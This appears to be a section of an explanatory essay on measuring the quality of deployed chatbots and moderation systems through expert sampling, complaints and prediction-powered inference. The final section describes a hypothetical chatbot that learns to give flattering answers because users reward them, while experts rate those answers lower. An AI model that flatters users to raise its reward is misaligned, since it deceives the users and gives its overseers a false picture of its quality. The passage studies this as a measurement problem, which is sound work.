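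An audit of the social network Bluesky gives an idea of how much can go unflagged. Its default moderation service labels harmful posts, using both automatic tools and user reports. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, judged 1,000 labelled posts themselves and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. They then judged 1,000 random posts and found that the service had labelled only 22.2% of those they considered harmful. Someone who checked only labelled posts would have thought the service was working well. (The second figure is less precise, because it depends only on the harmful posts among the random thousand, and the researchers may have been stricter than Bluesky's policy.)

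Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can give a similarly incomplete picture. About 5% of the users of ChatEHR, Stanford Medicine's chatbot for searching patient records, rate its answers, and two-thirds of the ratings are positive. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) also compared the chatbot's summaries from a 10% sample of conversations with the records. The 719 summaries contained an average of 2.33 claims each that the records contradicted or did not support. A summary with a misdated test may still be useful, so this doesn't prove the ratings wrong, but nobody could have calculated the average number of unsupported or contradicted claims from the ratings.

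Random review needs a large sample when errors are rare. If an expert reads 1,000 unflagged answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper 95% limit is roughly three divided by the sample size). At that rate, the 6,950 unflagged answers would contain 21 errors, slightly more than the actual number. The protocol for a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients for colonoscopy, *A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial*, has clinicians review a random 10% of sessions each week. They increase this to 25% if major errors appear in at least 1% of the sessions audited over two weeks. If the chatbot makes a major error in 1% of sessions, an audit of 100 sessions has a 37% chance of finding none.

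Experts can divide their time between flagged and unflagged answers and still estimate the overall error rate, as long as they choose at random within each group. Suppose they read one in five flagged answers and one in 20 unflagged ones, 958 in all. They should expect to find 16 errors in the first group and one in the second. Multiplying the first count by 5 and the second by 20 gives 16 × 5 + 1 × 20 = 100, the true total. A plain random sample of 958 would find only about ten errors, and its estimate of the total would have about a third more variance. The estimate from the divided sample is most sensitive to chance in the unflagged group, where finding two errors instead of one would raise it by 20.

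*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, shows that confirmed complaints set a minimum on the number of errors a system missed. This minimum holds without any sampling, whoever chose to complain. If a platform removed a million posts and later confirmed user reports of 140,000 more that it should have removed, it caught at most 87.7% of the violations, even if every removal was correct. A platform that had promised to catch 95% would have broken its promise unless more than 62% of those confirmations were mistaken. But a small number of confirmed complaints doesn't show that the system missed few errors, because users may have stayed silent or reviewers may have rejected valid reports.

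### What happens to complaints in practice

Published accounts of deployed systems rarely report the share of complaints that experts confirm. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) offers an approximation, using data from a public website where an AI system comments on research papers. Users downvoted 283 of 27,587 comments. An AI judge, whose labels the researchers spot-checked, attributed 109 of the downvotes (38.5%) to comments that raised a false problem and 63 (22.3%) to correct points the author had dismissed. Most of the others concerned nitpicks or unreasonable requests for detail.

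For finding false comments, a yield of 38.5% is far better than the 2.6% in the example. But nobody labelled a random sample of the comments without downvotes. If a third of those were also false, the downvotes would hardly have helped. Experts in each paper's field might also have disagreed with the AI judge about which authors were right to object.

Complaints from professionals can be more informative, though few professionals write any. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined a US hospital system where AI software drafts notes of medical appointments. Doctors left written feedback on 467 of 50,123 appointments. After the researchers removed comments clearly unrelated to safety, 18.5% of the rest concerned medication errors, such as wrong doses. Of the 470 doctors, 415 wrote nothing, and one wrote 151 of the comments. Doctors may also correct a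 note without reporting the error. Nobody confirmed the individual reports, so these figures show what kinds of errors occur, but not how often.

With a larger public, sorting the complaints becomes a separate task. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?*, examined a year of feedback on six services of the Chinese platform WeChat, more than 50 million messages. Of the 10,000 they read by hand, 4,450 did not report a fault. Engineers' records for the year contained 509 faults with user feedback attached. Serious faults usually drew more reports, but one in the second-highest severity category drew only 15, while one in the lowest drew about 10,500. A team that sent experts only the most common complaints would have missed the fault with 15 reports.

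Some newer systems also try to identify who should fix a fault. *TRACE* (2026) gives each sign of dissatisfaction a weight, multiplies it by the software's confidence that the sign is present, and passes the conversation to a root-cause analysis if the highest result reaches 0.7. A thumbs-down always qualifies. A sign with a weight of 0.8 qualifies only if the confidence is at least 87.5%. Signs with a weight of 0.5 never qualify, however many occur together, because only the highest result counts.

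*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complete system for a chatbot that helps users of Argonne National Laboratory's supercomputers. When an answer fails, the software checks whether the chatbot had retrieved enough information and whether that information exists anywhere in the documentation. If the documentation lacks it, the failure goes to the people who write the documentation, and if the search missed it, to those who maintain the search. Over 2,174 exchanges, the share of failures that the software could not assign to anyone fell from 41.4% to 14.2%. Its assignments matched those of a panel of three experts in 123 of 150 cases, up from 108. But the software finds failures by analysing logs rather than waiting for complaints, so these results do not measure the yield from complaints either. No correction to the documentation had yet passed final human approval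 and reached the live chatbot.

### Correcting an average with expert samples

A developer who wants to know how good a chatbot is on average does not need an expert to find every error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to combine a few trusted labels with many cheap ones. The developer averages the cheap scores $f$ over all $N$ answers, has experts score a random $n$ of them, and adds the average difference between the expert scores $y$ and the cheap ones:

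$$\text{corrected average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

For example, a classifier trained on users' reactions gives 100,000 answers an average score of 0.80. Experts score 500 of those answers and give an average of 0.67, where the classifier gave 0.82. The experts' average is 0.15 lower, so the corrected estimate for all the answers is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. This is below the experts' own average because the classifier's scores suggest that the 500 answers were slightly better than the rest.

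The method needs a score that is easy to produce for every answer. Raw hearts are too sparse because users react to so few messages, but a classifier can score all of them. The answers that experts score must also be a random sample. If experts scored only answers that had drawn complaints, the measured difference between their scores and the classifier's would probably be too large. The developer must not train the classifier on the same expert scores. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the classifier's errors would then look smaller than they are, and the confidence interval would be too narrow.

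Whether the cheap scores save expert work depends on how closely they follow the experts'. If they are poor, the correction adds more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) therefore gives them an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\text{corrected average} = \bar{y}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n)$$

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the cheap scores. With very many cheap scores, the best weight is $\lambda = \rho\,\sigma_y/\sigma_f$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two kinds of score and $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_f$ are their standard deviations. The variance of the estimate is then

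$$\frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

Without cheap scores, the variance of the estimate would be $\sigma_y^2/n$, so they reduce it by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the two kinds of score. The table assumes that both kinds have the same variance.

| Correlation | Change in variance, weight 1 | Change in variance, best weight | Expert scores needed to match 1,000 without cheap scores |
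|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +40% | −9% | 910 |
| 0.5 | 0% | −25% | 750 |
| 0.8 | −60% | −64% | 360 |

In Allen and colleagues' fact-checking study, the average rating from 22 lay people had a correlation of 0.66 with the professionals' ratings, which would save about 44% of the expert work. The alarm from the start of this section would save very little when only 1% of answers are faulty, because its correlation with the truth is then about 0.11 and it reduces the variance by about 1%. If half the answers were faulty, the same alarm would save 25%. When errors are rare, an alarm is therefore much more useful for choosing what experts read than for correcting an average.

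Recent work mostly uses AI judges as the cheap signal and people as the expensive one. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings of language models in which earlier votes influence which two models people compare next. *LUCID* (2026) combines cheap ratings of every step in a model's reasoning with expert labels for a sample of the steps. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) offers a way to calculate how many human ratings such projects need. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that planners who count cheap labels as expert ones will collect too few expert labels. The same formulas would work with hearts or facial reactions, but a developer would first have to measure how well these correlate with expert judgment, which is largely unknown.

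### Why a corrected average does not correct the rewards

Training needs a score for each answer, and individual scores can be very wrong even when their average is correct. For example, half of a chatbot's answers might be flattering and half plain.

| | Cheap score | Expert score | Cheap score minus 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Plain answers | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
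| Average | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Subtracting 0.15 from every score makes the average right, but flattering answers still score 0.30 more than plain ones. Training responds to such gaps, so the correction would not change what the chatbot learns. The developer could instead estimate a separate correction for each kind of answer, such as −0.50 for flattering answers and +0.20 for plain ones. This requires enough expert scores for each kind, and someone must first think of flattery as a category. Giving hearts a low weight beside other rewards, as Han and colleagues did, limits the harm from the hearts' bias but does not correct it.

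The average correction also stops working once the developer trains the chatbot on the user score. If training raises the share of flattering answers from 50% to 90%, the average user score rises to 0.92 while the average expert score falls to 0.49. A developer who still subtracted 0.15 would report 0.77 and conclude that quality had improved from 0.65. The developer would now need to subtract 0.43, although neither users nor experts have changed their opinion of either kind of answer. Real training can also produce behaviour that hardly existed in the original sample, like the goodbyes that Meta's chatbot learned.

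Each new version of a chatbot therefore needs a new random sample of expert scores. Agarwal and colleagues make a similar point about content moderation audits, where a limit on the error rate calculated for an earlier period no longer holds for the current one. Even an unchanged chatbot needs new samples from time to time, because its users may become harsher, as Chatbot Arena's voters did.
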